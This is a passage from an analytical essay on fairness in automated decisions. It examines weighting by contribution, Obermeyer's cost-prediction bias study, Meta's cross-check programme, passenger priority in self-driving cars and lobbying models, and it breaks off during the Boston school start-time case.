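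Alexander's article caused an outcry. In 1968 David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier argued in a law review that the committee had measured people against its own middle-class values, and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. Thoreau avoided paid work when he could, and had little income and no dependants. A committee in his own town would probably not have predicted that people all over the world would read him.

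The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended a more careful version in 1969. He argued that because society invests a scarce resource in each patient, it may consider what patients have done for others and are likely to do in future, and that it should choose by lot between candidates who are about equal. James Childress, a theologian and ethicist, replied in 1970 that once doctors have decided who could benefit, the choice should be random or first come, first served. A lottery treats patients as having equal worth, and it spares those who lose from learning that a panel judged others more valuable.

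In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to nearly everyone with permanent kidney failure. The shortage had depended partly on how much the government was willing to spend, so the committee's choices had been more avoidable than they seemed.

### Does contribution earn protection?

The argument from desert is based on what people have already contributed, not on their future usefulness. A retired engineer who spent forty years building the city's water system may never do anything for it again, but many people feel the city owes her something. Someone who has only ever taken from others seems to have a weaker claim. If we think people deserve higher pay for working harder, we might also think they deserve to have harms to them given more weight.

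An AI system that weighted people by their contribution would need to measure it, and the figures it could easily get are poor measures. A salary depends on how rich the customers are and how few people can do the job. A surgeon who gives up operating on children for cosmetic work may earn twice as much while doing less good. Someone who cares for a disabled parent at home earns nothing, although a paid carer's work would appear in the national accounts. Tax payments have the same faults, and they also depend on how skilled a person's accountant is at reducing them.

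A weight based on contribution would also give less protection to people who are already unlucky. People don't choose their talents, their parents or the country they grow up in, and illness can end a career at thirty. The disadvantage could compound. If South loses its power more often because its residents earn less, their businesses will suffer, they will earn even less, and the system will be more likely to cut them off next time.

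Even if we could measure contribution perfectly and remove the effects of luck, it would not follow that contributors deserve more protection from harm, because people can deserve one thing without deserving another. The best pupil in a class deserves the highest mark, but she doesn't deserve to see the school nurse before a classmate who is bleeding. Similarly, the engineer may deserve her pension, a medal or a street named after her, but that doesn't require the city to treat her broken hip as worse than her neighbour's.

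Most contributors have also already been paid for their work, though not always fairly. If the engineer's pay was fair, a higher harm weight would reward her a second time by shifting harm to someone else. If her pay was unfair, the people who underpaid her should make up the difference, and they are probably not the people the system would harm to protect her.

The most persuasive cases for giving weight to contribution involve schemes that people pay into. A worker who has paid unemployment insurance for twenty years has a claim to benefits that someone who never joined may lack. But her claim comes from the scheme's rules and covers only what the scheme promised. It doesn't entitle her to an ambulance before a more seriously injured person who never paid. Even within the scheme, wrongly refusing benefits to two people harms them equally if it leaves them equally hungry, however long each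 has contributed.

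## How commercial value enters deployed systems

The Seattle committee discussed what it thought a patient was worth, but most systems that give weight to money are built without that discussion. A developer predicts spending because billing data is easy to get, or a company adds extra checks before it acts against its most valuable customers. Both choices can move harm from one group to another, as happened with a hospital algorithm and a social network's moderation system.

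### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products, using records from a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems were applying such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

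The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs forward for the programme. It referred everyone else above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

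Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and has medical bills of $12,000 a year. The other sees a doctor less often because she can't easily get time off work, and her care costs $8,000. Software trained on many such records will predict lower costs for patients like the second woman and give her a lower score. She may then miss the programme because she was already getting less care.

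Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score. If we measure need by the number of illnesses, the software gave each illness in a Black patient about four fifths of the weight it gave an illness in a white patient.

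A developer could easily have missed this, because the software predicted costs well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Comparing average costs across the whole sample wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Black patients cost more overall because they were much sicker, but they cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses.

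Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients get less care because they have more trouble with transport, work and childcare, and that distrust of doctors and discrimination by them also reduce the care Black patients receive. Because the algorithm's target was cost, these disadvantages led it to give less weight to harm to the patients who faced them.

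To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest:

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
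| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation, and no model the researchers trained came close to it. In the simulation, they repeatedly replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off.

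Predicting cost made some sense, since the programmes exist partly to save money. But according to the evidence, such programmes don't reduce total costs. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care. A hospital interested only in its budget would therefore have done better to predict emergency and hospital costs, which would also have raised the share of Black patients selected. It would have to put patients' needs ahead of money only if it went further and predicted illness instead of avoidable costs.

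The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each score band. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the software's maker, the company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

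In October 2019, two New York regulators wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth about the Impact Pro software. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" and told the company to either show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it.

Researchers have since worked on catching such targets before a system goes live. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three targets from the records of only 1,024 patients. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the health system and the developer should have audited the cost target before launch. It also argues that health systems need to check who actually enrols, because enrolment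 depends on factors such as trust and language.

Algorithms still commonly predict cost. Medicare pays private insurers over $450 billion a year to cover more than half of its members, and adjusts the payments for how ill each member is. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains that the formula predicts each person's spending from past data, which can perpetuate old disparities. Spending is a more natural target here, since the formula's purpose is to cover insurers' costs. But if doctors have spent too little on some group in the past, insurers will receive too little for covering that group now.

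### Extra reviews for valuable accounts

A company can also treat certain people differently after its model has made a decision, without changing the model. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has done this since 2013 with a programme called cross-check. When its systems find that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, Meta usually removes it. If the user is on a cross-check list, employees or contractors review the post first.

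In October 2021 Meta's cross-check lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, according to the company's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The lists included politicians, celebrities, publishers, human rights defenders and advertisers "of high value". Meta included these advertisers partly "to protect revenue". Until September 2020 most employees could add someone to a list.

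The programme became widely known in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published documents from former employee Frances Haugen. Meta then sought advice from its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022) describes up to five reviews of a listed user's post. After the initial finding, the post went to a regional team, then to a team that could apply exceptions unavailable to most reviewers, and sometimes on to lawyers, public-policy staff and senior executives. The post stayed up throughout. The process ended if any reviewer judged the post acceptable, and Meta could remove it only if the first two teams both found a violation.

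Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. If the system flags a harmless post by an ordinary user, it comes down without further review. If the author is on a list, the post comes down only if two reviewers both make the same mistake, which happens 1% of the time. But if a listed author's post does break the rules, there is a 19% chance that at least one reviewer will wrongly clear it. The extra reviews greatly reduce the author's risk of wrongful removal but increase the risk to everyone the post might hurt.

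Even when the reviewers reached the right decision, they were slow. Decisions took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. One decision took 222 days. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up, so removing it after five days prevents only a small part of the harm.

Most of the people who bore that harm were not on any list. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The images stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed a review backlog. The Oversight Board found it hard to understand how such a post, from an account with over 100 million followers, had not gone to the front of the queue.

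Cross-check also affected ordinary users whose posts broke no rules. From 2021 Meta let software select posts from any user for a second review, but reviewers had to deal with listed users first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta went ahead with the original penalty. When reviewers did look at these posts, they cleared 70–80% of them, so Meta was probably removing many harmless posts because reviewers hadn't reached them in time.

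### Meta's defence and the Board's answer

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the programme in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) as a way to avoid wrongly removing posts, such as journalists' reports from war zones. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million errors daily. In different periods, cross-check reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the listed users' posts they examined, which means the extra reviews did prevent many wrongful removals.

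Meta also argues that removing a post from a popular account affects more people. The number of people affected is a legitimate consideration, but a harmful post from the same account also reaches more people. A large audience is therefore a good reason to review a post quickly, but not to leave it up longer.

The Board concluded that Meta's cross-check programme was "more directly structured and calibrated" to meet business needs than to protect vulnerable voices. One piece of evidence was that Meta ranked listed users by how much trouble a mistake would cause inside the company. The highest level was for mistakes that would bring complaints to the chief executive or chief operating officer. Meta had clear rules for listing business partners and government leaders but no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists or human rights defenders to include. It also gave the Board no evidence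 that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

In March 2023 Meta answered the Board's 32 recommendations. It accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, said it was still studying one, and rejected five. It accepted a recommendation not to delay all action on posts that might be severe violations, although it said it already removed some of the worst posts while reviews were pending. It agreed to separate business interests from human rights "wherever possible". It refused to mark listed accounts publicly, saying this would make them targets and encourage people to exploit the system. It also refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts gained during the extra reviews, the most direct measure of the harm.

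The Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlog of posts from listed users and more than halved a separate list of automatic exemptions from enforcement. The review lists still exist under a new name, Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. In a report on the second half of 2024, Meta said it could not share how many entities it was adding to them.

According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend cross-check to more users, and afterwards put more money into a system that sends decisions to several reviewers and follows the majority. That should help ordinary users, since it doesn't depend on being on a list. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, sets out the highlights of Meta's following report, which don't mention cross-check. So by 2026 the programme was larger and apparently faster, but people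 outside Meta still had little means of checking how much harm the delays caused.

### Paid service and paid protection

Firms routinely treat paying customers better, and usually nobody objects. Allowing this only when it leaves nobody else worse off would rule out too much. For example, if a delivery firm's driver visits a subscriber first, someone else's parcel arrives later.

Suppose an electricity company has to disconnect 100 of 1,000 homes in each shortage and chooses them at random, so every home has a 10% chance of losing power. The company then sells a tariff that guarantees no disconnection. If it spends the fees on batteries that can supply the homes on this tariff, those homes keep their power and nobody else is worse off. If it spends nothing on supply and 500 homes buy the tariff, all 100 disconnections fall on the other 500, and their risk doubles to 20%. If 900 homes buy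 it, the remaining 100 lose power in every shortage.

The company is selling a service if it uses the batteries, but without them it is selling protection from a harm that it then imposes on the neighbours. In that case, people buy partly to escape the risk that other buyers have created. Although the tariff is open to everyone, those who cannot pay end up with all of that risk.

The test is therefore whether the people who lose out still get what they are owed. A customer who chose cheap delivery by Friday and gets the parcel on Friday has no complaint, even if a subscriber got one on Tuesday. But the company took a fair lottery away from the neighbours in the power cut without asking them. Even if they had agreed, their agreement would mean little if they had no other supplier. Similarly, accepting a social network's terms of service is weak evidence that someone has agreed to let a celebrity's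 abuse of them stay online.

Under cross-check, an advertiser's flagged post stays up during review, so the advertiser loses nothing while the people the post harms wait. Meta could instead hide the post and charge the advertiser for a decision within the hour, using the fee to hire more reviewers. If the system had flagged the post by mistake, the advertiser would lose an hour of publicity.

Meta might reply that advertising pays for a network everyone else uses for free, so other users benefit when Meta protects its revenue. This is reasonable for minor harms, because most people would put up with a little more spam to avoid a subscription. But the benefit is spread over billions of people, while the harm from intimate images falls on one person, and a free account does not make up for it.

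### A car that protects its passengers

Self-driving cars are a harder case because car buyers legitimately pay for safety. A manufacturer can sell better seat belts and airbags, which protect passengers without endangering anyone else, or better sensors, which also protect pedestrians. The difficulty arises when the software has to choose between a risk to the passengers and a risk to someone outside the car.

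Such choices don't have to be dramatic. Suppose a car detects a shape that is a pedestrian with probability p. Braking hard does an expected 1 unit of harm to the passengers, and failing to brake would do 200 units to a pedestrian. If the passengers have a harm weight of w and the pedestrian has a weight of 1, the car should brake when

200p > w

If harm to everyone counts equally, the vehicle brakes once the chance that the shape is a person exceeds 0.5%. If harm to passengers counts ten times as much, it brakes only above 5%. It would then drive on at a 4% chance of hitting someone to spare its passengers a few jolts.

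If a manufacturer offered a $3,000 "passenger priority" upgrade that protected passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk, most people would be appalled. Including it in the price of every car is no better for pedestrians. They receive none of the money, and people who can't afford such a car bear the extra risk without getting the protection.

One defence is that people may put their own lives first, so a passenger may buy a car that does this for them. Parfit argued that strangers do not share this permission, but a manufacturer acting for a customer isn't quite a stranger. Still, an agent isn't permitted to do everything a client wants. For example, a bodyguard may step between a client and an attacker, but may not use a passer-by as a shield.

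Suppose a rock falls onto the road, and the car can either hit it, breaking the passenger's leg, or swerve onto the pavement and break a pedestrian's leg. The injuries are equal, so adding them up favors neither choice, but swerving would shift the passenger's danger onto someone who had nothing to do with it, which the bodyguard may not do. In 2017 a German government ethics commission similarly said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

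The right choice is less clear if a pedestrian steps into the road and the car can avoid them only by hitting a wall. If the wall would only bruise the passenger, the car should hit it. If hitting the wall would hurt the passenger as badly as the car would hurt the pedestrian, braking as hard as possible and staying in lane seems a reasonable default, because other road users can predict it. This default happens to favour the passenger here and the pedestrian in the case of the rock, so it doesn't depend on who bought the car.

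The best argument for favouring passengers in self-driving cars is that people might not buy the cars otherwise. In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that most people thought a car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers. Suppose ordinary cars kill 6 people per billion kilometres, while self-driving cars kill 2 if they weigh everyone equally and 2.2 if they favour passengers. If favouring passengers raises self-driving cars' share of traffic from 30% to 60%, total deaths per 100 billion kilometres fall from 480 to 372.

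On those figures, even pedestrians might be safer overall if the cars gave them less weight. But the figures assume that equal weights would halve the cars' share of traffic, and survey answers about rare crashes are weak evidence of that. Price and convenience may matter much more to buyers. In this argument, every death also counts equally, and the passengers' higher weight is only a way of getting safer cars onto the road. The argument therefore supports only the smallest preference for passengers that would persuade people to switch, and none once they would buy the cars without it.

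## Lobbying power: how it changes a weight and whether it ever should

A car maker favours its passengers because they are its customers, but a grid operator may favour a district because its residents' association has a good lawyer and access to the mayor. Constituency pressure is lobbying, protest, litigation or threats by an organised group to change how a system treats that group. The people who apply it often have a real grievance and usually break no rules, but many groups with equally serious grievances can't apply any pressure.

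### Why some groups organise

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually won't act together on a shared interest, even when every member would gain.

Suppose a second cable would save each of South's 4,000 residents $30, and a campaign to get it would cost $40,000. Together the residents would gain $120,000, three times the cost. But each resident gets the cable whether or not she pays her $10 share, and her $10 will hardly affect the campaign's chances. Residents who consider only their own interests will therefore keep their money. If one factory owner stood to gain the whole $120,000, the owner would pay for the campaign alone.

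In an encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson notes that a person who acts for a group of ten gets a tenth of the resulting benefit, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Small groups also find it easier to notice who hasn't contributed. Elhauge, in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review*, describes this as the standard explanation of how small groups with few votes can win at the expense of large majorities.

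Some large groups do organise, usually by offering members something that other people can't get. American farm organisations collect dues through farmers' cooperatives and insurance companies, and doctors' associations offer journals and referrals. Many trade unions have made membership a condition of employment. The unemployed have no workplace where they could do the same. Olson concludes that collective action tends to favour people who are already well placed.

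Olson's "forgotten groups" include migrant farm workers, taxpayers and consumers, who could at least organise in principle. Foreigners can't vote for the officials whose systems affect them, and they may not know whom to lobby. Young children depend on adults to speak for them, and people who aren't born yet can't speak at all. Charities sometimes lobby for such groups, though Olson admits that his theory offers little insight into these lobbies. Such lobbying can be effective, but it protects a group only as long as the group's cause appeals to donors.

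### How contributions become a weight

The economists Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, developed a model of how organised groups influence trade policy. It shows exactly how political pressure can turn into a harm weight:

1. A decision-maker gives each option the score C + aW. Here C is the total contributions that groups will pay if the decision-maker chooses that option, W is everyone's total welfare in money before contributions, and a is how much the decision-maker cares about welfare relative to contributions.
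2. Each organised group announces in advance what it will pay under each option. Unorganised groups offer nothing.
3. A group's offers match its preferences, so if one option is worth a dollar more to the group than another, it offers a dollar more for it.
4. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest score and collects the money.

If an option makes an organised group one dollar better off, C rises by 1 and aW rises by a, so the score rises by 1 + a. If it makes an unorganised group one dollar better off, the score rises by only a. The decision-maker therefore behaves like someone maximising a weighted sum, as Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) explain in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* An organised group counts more than an unorganised one by a factor of

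(1 + a)/a = 1 + 1/a

In the power-cut example, suppose North is organised and South isn't. To leave income out of it for now, suppose also that avoiding one unit of harm is worth a dollar to everyone. The official spares North if

20,000(1 + a) > 24,000a

which is true when a is below 5. This is the same threshold as before, since an a of 5 makes a northerner count 1.2 times as much as a southerner.

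Buying this protection can be cheap. Cutting off South does $4,000 more harm than cutting off North. If a is 2, choosing South lowers the official's score by 8,000, so North has to pay only slightly more than $8,000, or about 80 cents per resident, to avoid a loss of $2 each. If a were 10, North would have to pay $40,000 to avoid a $20,000 loss, so it wouldn't pay.

If South organises as well, both districts count as 1 + a, and the official cuts off North, the same choice as under equal weights. But when a is 2, South must offer $12,000 to beat North's highest offer. If neither district had lobbied, South would have kept its power for nothing.

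Organising everyone also fails to restore equal weights if some groups have more money. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of willingness to pay, that northerners would pay $3 to avoid a unit of harm and southerners $1. North can then offer up to $60,000 and South only $24,000, so with an a of 2, South loses its power again.

Threats work the same way. If a group can cost the operator a dollar in legal fees or bad publicity for every dollar of harm it suffers, the operator has as much reason to spare the group as if it had offered a dollar.

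### Estimates from American trade policy

Goldberg and Maggi (1999) estimated *a* from American trade policy in 1983. They looked at which of 107 manufacturing industries were protected from imports by measures such as quotas and anti-dumping duties, and classed an industry as organised if its political contributions exceeded a threshold. Grossman and Helpman's model predicts that protection rises with the ratio of domestic output to imports in organised industries and falls with it in unorganised ones. The data fitted the prediction for unorganised industries but only weakly supported the one for organised industries.

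In an earlier version, Goldberg and Maggi (1997) put the weight on welfare at 50 to 88 times the weight on contributions. An organised industry would then count only 1% to 2% more than an unorganised one. The published estimates imply a similar range, about 52 to 70 times. Goldberg and Maggi could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

A 2% advantage wouldn't move the blackout from North to South, because that takes a 20% advantage. It would change the decision only when the total harms of two options were within about 2% of each other.

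Goldberg and Maggi called their estimate "surprisingly high". Economists often cite trade protection as a policy that organised producers obtain at consumers' expense, so they expected contributions to matter more. The estimate is high because American trade was fairly open, with these barriers covering only 13% of an industry's imports on average. In the model, a government that grants so little protection to industries that pay for it must care a great deal about welfare.

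Imai and colleagues give reasons to distrust this inference. The amounts that industries paid barely affect the estimate, because the researchers used them only to decide which industries were organised. But in the model, a group pays just enough to make up for the welfare the official gives up, as North does with its $8,000. If industries get valuable protection for small contributions, the government can't care very much about the welfare it gives up.

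A 2005 study by Hiau Looi Kee, Marcelo Olarreaga and Peri Silva did use the amounts, comparing what foreign lobbies paid for lower American tariffs with the tariff revenue the United States lost. Its results suggested that the government valued contributions five times as much as welfare, which makes a equal to 0.2. If the same figure applied to domestic groups, an organised group would count six times as much as an unorganised one.

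Imai and colleagues also simulated data in which nobody bought protection. Organised industries received a quota whenever imports passed a fixed level. When they applied the standard method to these data, they got estimates like the published ones. So the method can produce a high weight on welfare even when nobody is buying protection.

*Protection for Sale with Imperfect Rent Capturing* (Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann, 2005) made a different correction, allowing for the fact that a government collects less money from a quota than from a tariff, and still estimated a large weight on welfare. But it used a version of the same model, so it doesn't answer the doubts about whether the model describes what happened.

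### From tariffs to algorithms

An estimate for Congress in 1983 is a poor guide to how much pressure affects an algorithm. Politicians care about welfare partly because voters may notice when a policy hurts them. Far fewer people will notice a change to a threshold in a grid operator's software, so whoever makes it may have less reason to worry about the people it harms. But an engineer has no election campaign to pay for and may not know which districts are organised. Pressure probably affects software most when it reaches a manager who can change the settings without explaining why.

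Even a small advantage can affect the results of a system that makes many close decisions. Suppose software ranks 10,000 road repairs by how much harm each would prevent, and 300 have scores within 2% of one another. A 2% bonus could move a repair from the bottom of those 300 to the top. If the same streets get the bonus every year because their residents are organised, others may wait a very long time.

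Lobbying can also succeed by preventing a change. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, point out that firms often lobby to block a proposal, and the only result is that the law stays the same. Similarly, an operator might drop a plan to correct an old formula after the district that benefits from it complains, and anyone who later checked the software for changes would find none.

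### Pressure as a source of information

Economists have mostly studied lobbying as a trade of money for policy, while political scientists have mostly studied it as a way of giving officials information. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, researchers still don't know whether lobbying helps or harms the public overall.

If pressure carries information, designers have a reason to listen to it. Suppose a city's snowplough software leaves a quiet cul-de-sac until last. The residents protest, and the city learns that a care home at the end of the street can't get its night staff in. The designers had no record of this and might never have found out without the protest.

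*Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2011) tries to separate the effect of information from the effect of money. Congress often suspends the tariff on a product for two or three years at the request of a firm that imports it. Before Congress decides, a federal agency asks American producers of similar goods whether they object. The paper examines more than 1,400 requests from 1999 to 2006. Producers objected to about one in five, and Congress granted about four in five overall.

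A firm's objection clearly reduced a request's chances even if the firm spent nothing on lobbying, and this effect was substantially larger than that of lobbying expenditure on either side. If Congress responded only to money, an objection without lobbying expenditure should have made no difference, so Ludema and colleagues conclude that information matters.

This is good evidence that groups can influence policy without paying, but an objection may do more than provide information. Under Congress's guidelines, a suspension should raise no objection, because the final bill needs unanimous consent. A firm that objects may therefore be using something like a veto, whatever its letter says about the harm. The guidelines aren't strict, since nearly half of the requests that broke them succeeded. But the agency also questioned producers and not their customers, so producers could object much more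 easily.

The snowplough case supports listening to protests, but it doesn't support giving the street a higher weight. The protest corrected the city's estimate of how much harm a late snowplough would do there. With the right estimate, the city would send the plough earlier even under equal weights.

### Pressure as a measure of intensity

Pressure might show how much people stand to lose, which the vote on the power cut didn't. People rarely spend an evening at a planning meeting about something that hardly affects them. When thirty parents turn up to oppose a change to a school bus route, the council has some reason to think the change would cause them serious trouble.

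But effort is a reliable sign of harm only among people who find it equally easy to make. A night-shift nurse may lose more from the new route than any parent at the meeting but be unable to attend. A donation of $1,000 is a much greater sacrifice for a household on $30,000 than for one on $300,000. A council that treats silence as indifference will underestimate harm to people who have little time or money, or who don't speak the language of the meeting.

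Lobbying pressure is also a poor measure of total harm. Suppose a rule would cost one company $1 million and save a million households $2 each. The company will fight hard, but hardly any household will write a letter to save $2. The company has more at stake than any single household, but together the households would gain twice what the company would lose.

### The right of elected bodies to decide

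Some people would say that philosophers and engineers have no right to correct the results of politics. Citizens in a democracy elect representatives to settle disputes about whose interests come first, and they are free to lobby those representatives. If North persuades the council to protect it, the grid operator should respect the council's decision.

This is a good reason for an operator to follow the law, even where its staff would prefer different weights, but not a reason to think the law is fair. A council may have the right to close a library and still be wrong to close it. The argument also applies only to what an elected body has decided, so it doesn't cover a councillor who phones the operator and asks for North to get special treatment.

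A council that wants harm to northerners to count 1.3 times as much can put that number in a public rule and defend it to the people of South. That may be difficult, which is presumably why people who want favourable treatment often ask for it privately by phone.

### Competition between groups

*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) offers a more hopeful view of lobbying, in which competition between groups should tend to remove the most wasteful policies. Suppose a subsidy gives farmers $100 million and costs taxpayers $110 million. If it instead cost taxpayers $200 million to give farmers the same amount, taxpayers would have a stronger reason to oppose it. Farmers would also have less reason to lobby for it, because they would get less out of each dollar the government takes.

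If the two districts competed in this way, South would have the advantage, because it stands to lose 24,000 units and North only 20,000. But South can use it only if its residents organise. Lefebvre and Martimort, in *Reform for Sale*, explain that simple models of groups bidding for influence predict efficient policies because they leave out the difficulties of collective action. In their own model, groups can pay an official for a result they like but can't demand compensation for one they dislike. Groups that want the same result then each leave the others to pay for it. For a given total stake, smaller groups have more influence, and the weaker of two opposing groups may not take part.

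Groups may also respond to each other less than Becker's theory suggests. Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* tested this on decisions about which species to add to the American endangered species list. Interest groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but the results didn't support the hypothesis that pressure from one group affects pressure from its opponents. The evidence covers only one area of policy, but Becker's argument depends on groups responding to their opponents' pressure.

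Lobbying itself can also be expensive. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (2016) contrasts Becker with the economist Gordon Tullock, who emphasised what people waste in competing for political favours. If North and South each hire lawyers to argue about the blackout, the fees don't keep anyone warm. Even perfect competition would only limit waste in dollars, which isn't the same as limiting harm when one side is much poorer.

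### Plans that people won't accept

The practical argument for giving way to pressure is that the fairest plan does no good if a powerful group can stop it. Suppose a city's present lorry routes do 200 units of harm a year, and an AI system finds routes that would do 100. Hauliers threaten to block the depots, and the city thinks the new routes have only a 30% chance of surviving. If they fail, the old routes return. A compromise that the hauliers accept would do 130 units of harm a year.

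| Plan | Harm if it works | Chance that it works | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best routes | 100 | 30% | 170 |
| Compromise | 130 | 100% | 130 |

The city should probably choose the compromise, even though the table counts everyone's harm equally. The hauliers' power affects only the chance that each plan works, so the city doesn't have to pretend that an hour of a haulier's time matters more than anyone else's.

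Keeping power out of the weights has practical advantages. If the hauliers lose the ability to block the depots, the city can update the probability and the system will recommend the better routes. A higher weight could stay in the software for years after everyone had forgotten the threat. The city can also see that the concession adds 30 units of harm, and consider whether it would be better to pay the hauliers directly.

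A city still has reasons to resist this pressure. Managers who dislike conflict may overestimate the chance that a plan will fail, and giving in to one group encourages others to make threats. A city that expects many such disputes should take those future threats into account, and they may justify refusing a compromise that looks better in a single case.

### Evidence or power?

A harm enters the weighted sum as wᵢuᵢ, the weight multiplied by the size of the harm. An organised group can increase this number by showing that the harm is larger than the designers thought, which raises uᵢ, or by penalising the operator for harming its members, which in effect raises wᵢ. Equal consideration rules out the second kind of pressure but allows the first, because wrong estimates of harm lead to bad decisions even when the weights are equal.

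From outside, a change prompted by a group's evidence can look the same as one prompted by its lobbying power. In both cases, the group complains, the operator adjusts the software, and the blackout moves somewhere else. One can tell them apart by asking whether the same evidence from an unorganised group would have had the same effect.

Suppose North's association writes to the operator, listing 300 homes with medicines that need refrigeration and threatening to sue. The operator raises its estimate of harm in North by 30%. If a district nurse in South had sent a similar list with no threat, the operator would have raised its estimate for South by 10%. The list justifies a 10% increase for North, and the remaining 20 percentage points are a response to the threat. An operator can try to separate the two before it acts by having the list assessed by someone who doesn't know who sent it or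 what else the letter said.

Passing this test isn't enough if only one group can afford to collect evidence. Suppose the operator overlooked medicines when it estimated the harm of a blackout, and the true harm in both districts is 30% higher than its estimates. The true totals are 26,000 for North and 31,200 for South, so it should cut off North, where the harm is lower. But only North can pay for a study. The operator corrects North's figure to 26,000, leaves South's at 24,000, and cuts off South. North's evidence was accurate, and the operator would have accepted the same study from South. Its mistake was correcting one district's estimate without checking whether the same harm occurred in the other.

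A further difficulty is that spending on lobbying can be evidence of harm. In the model that Ludema and colleagues use, a firm that would suffer moderate harm from a tariff suspension sends an objection, and one that would suffer severe harm also pays for lobbying, because only a firm with a lot to lose would spend the money. An unorganised group can't supply this kind of evidence. But spending is informative only if the groups have similar resources, and an operator usually has better ways to measure harm. For example, it can ask a random sample of residents in both districts what happened to them in the last blackout. It would then learn very little more from knowing that one district hired a lobbyist.

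The same reasoning applies when a group sues and wins. If the court finds that the operator's estimate was wrong, the operator should correct it for everyone the error affected. An operator that corrects it only for the district that sued is still responding to that district's power, even though the complaint was justified.

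## Four cases of pressure on an algorithm or formula

In an invented power cut, we can decide what each district knew and what it threatened. Real disputes are harder to judge because the same people often offer good arguments and apply legal pressure. Four American disputes, over school timetables, donated livers, hate speech and air pollution, involved both evidence and power in different proportions.

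### School start times in Boston

Boston's public schools start at different times so that one bus can serve several of them each morning. In 2017 most of the 125 schools began at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. Under a 1990 policy, schools were supposed to rotate through these times every five years, but nobody enforced it. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, found that elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Poorer teenagers were also more likely to start before 7:30. Scharfenberg, in *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer*, reported that parents generally preferred a start between 8:00 and 9:00, and that schools in whiter, better-off areas were more likely to have one.

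Bertsimas and his two doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already redesigned the city's bus routes, which took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year. They then helped the district choose new start times. Their method gives each possible timetable a cost:

C = Σ a(S, t) + Σ b(S, t, S′, t′)

Here a is the penalty for giving school S the start time t, and b is the penalty for a pair of schools whose times make it hard for one bus to serve both. A high school that starts before 8:00 adds to the first sum, and two distant schools that start ten minutes apart add to the second. The software picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this until the total penalty stops falling.

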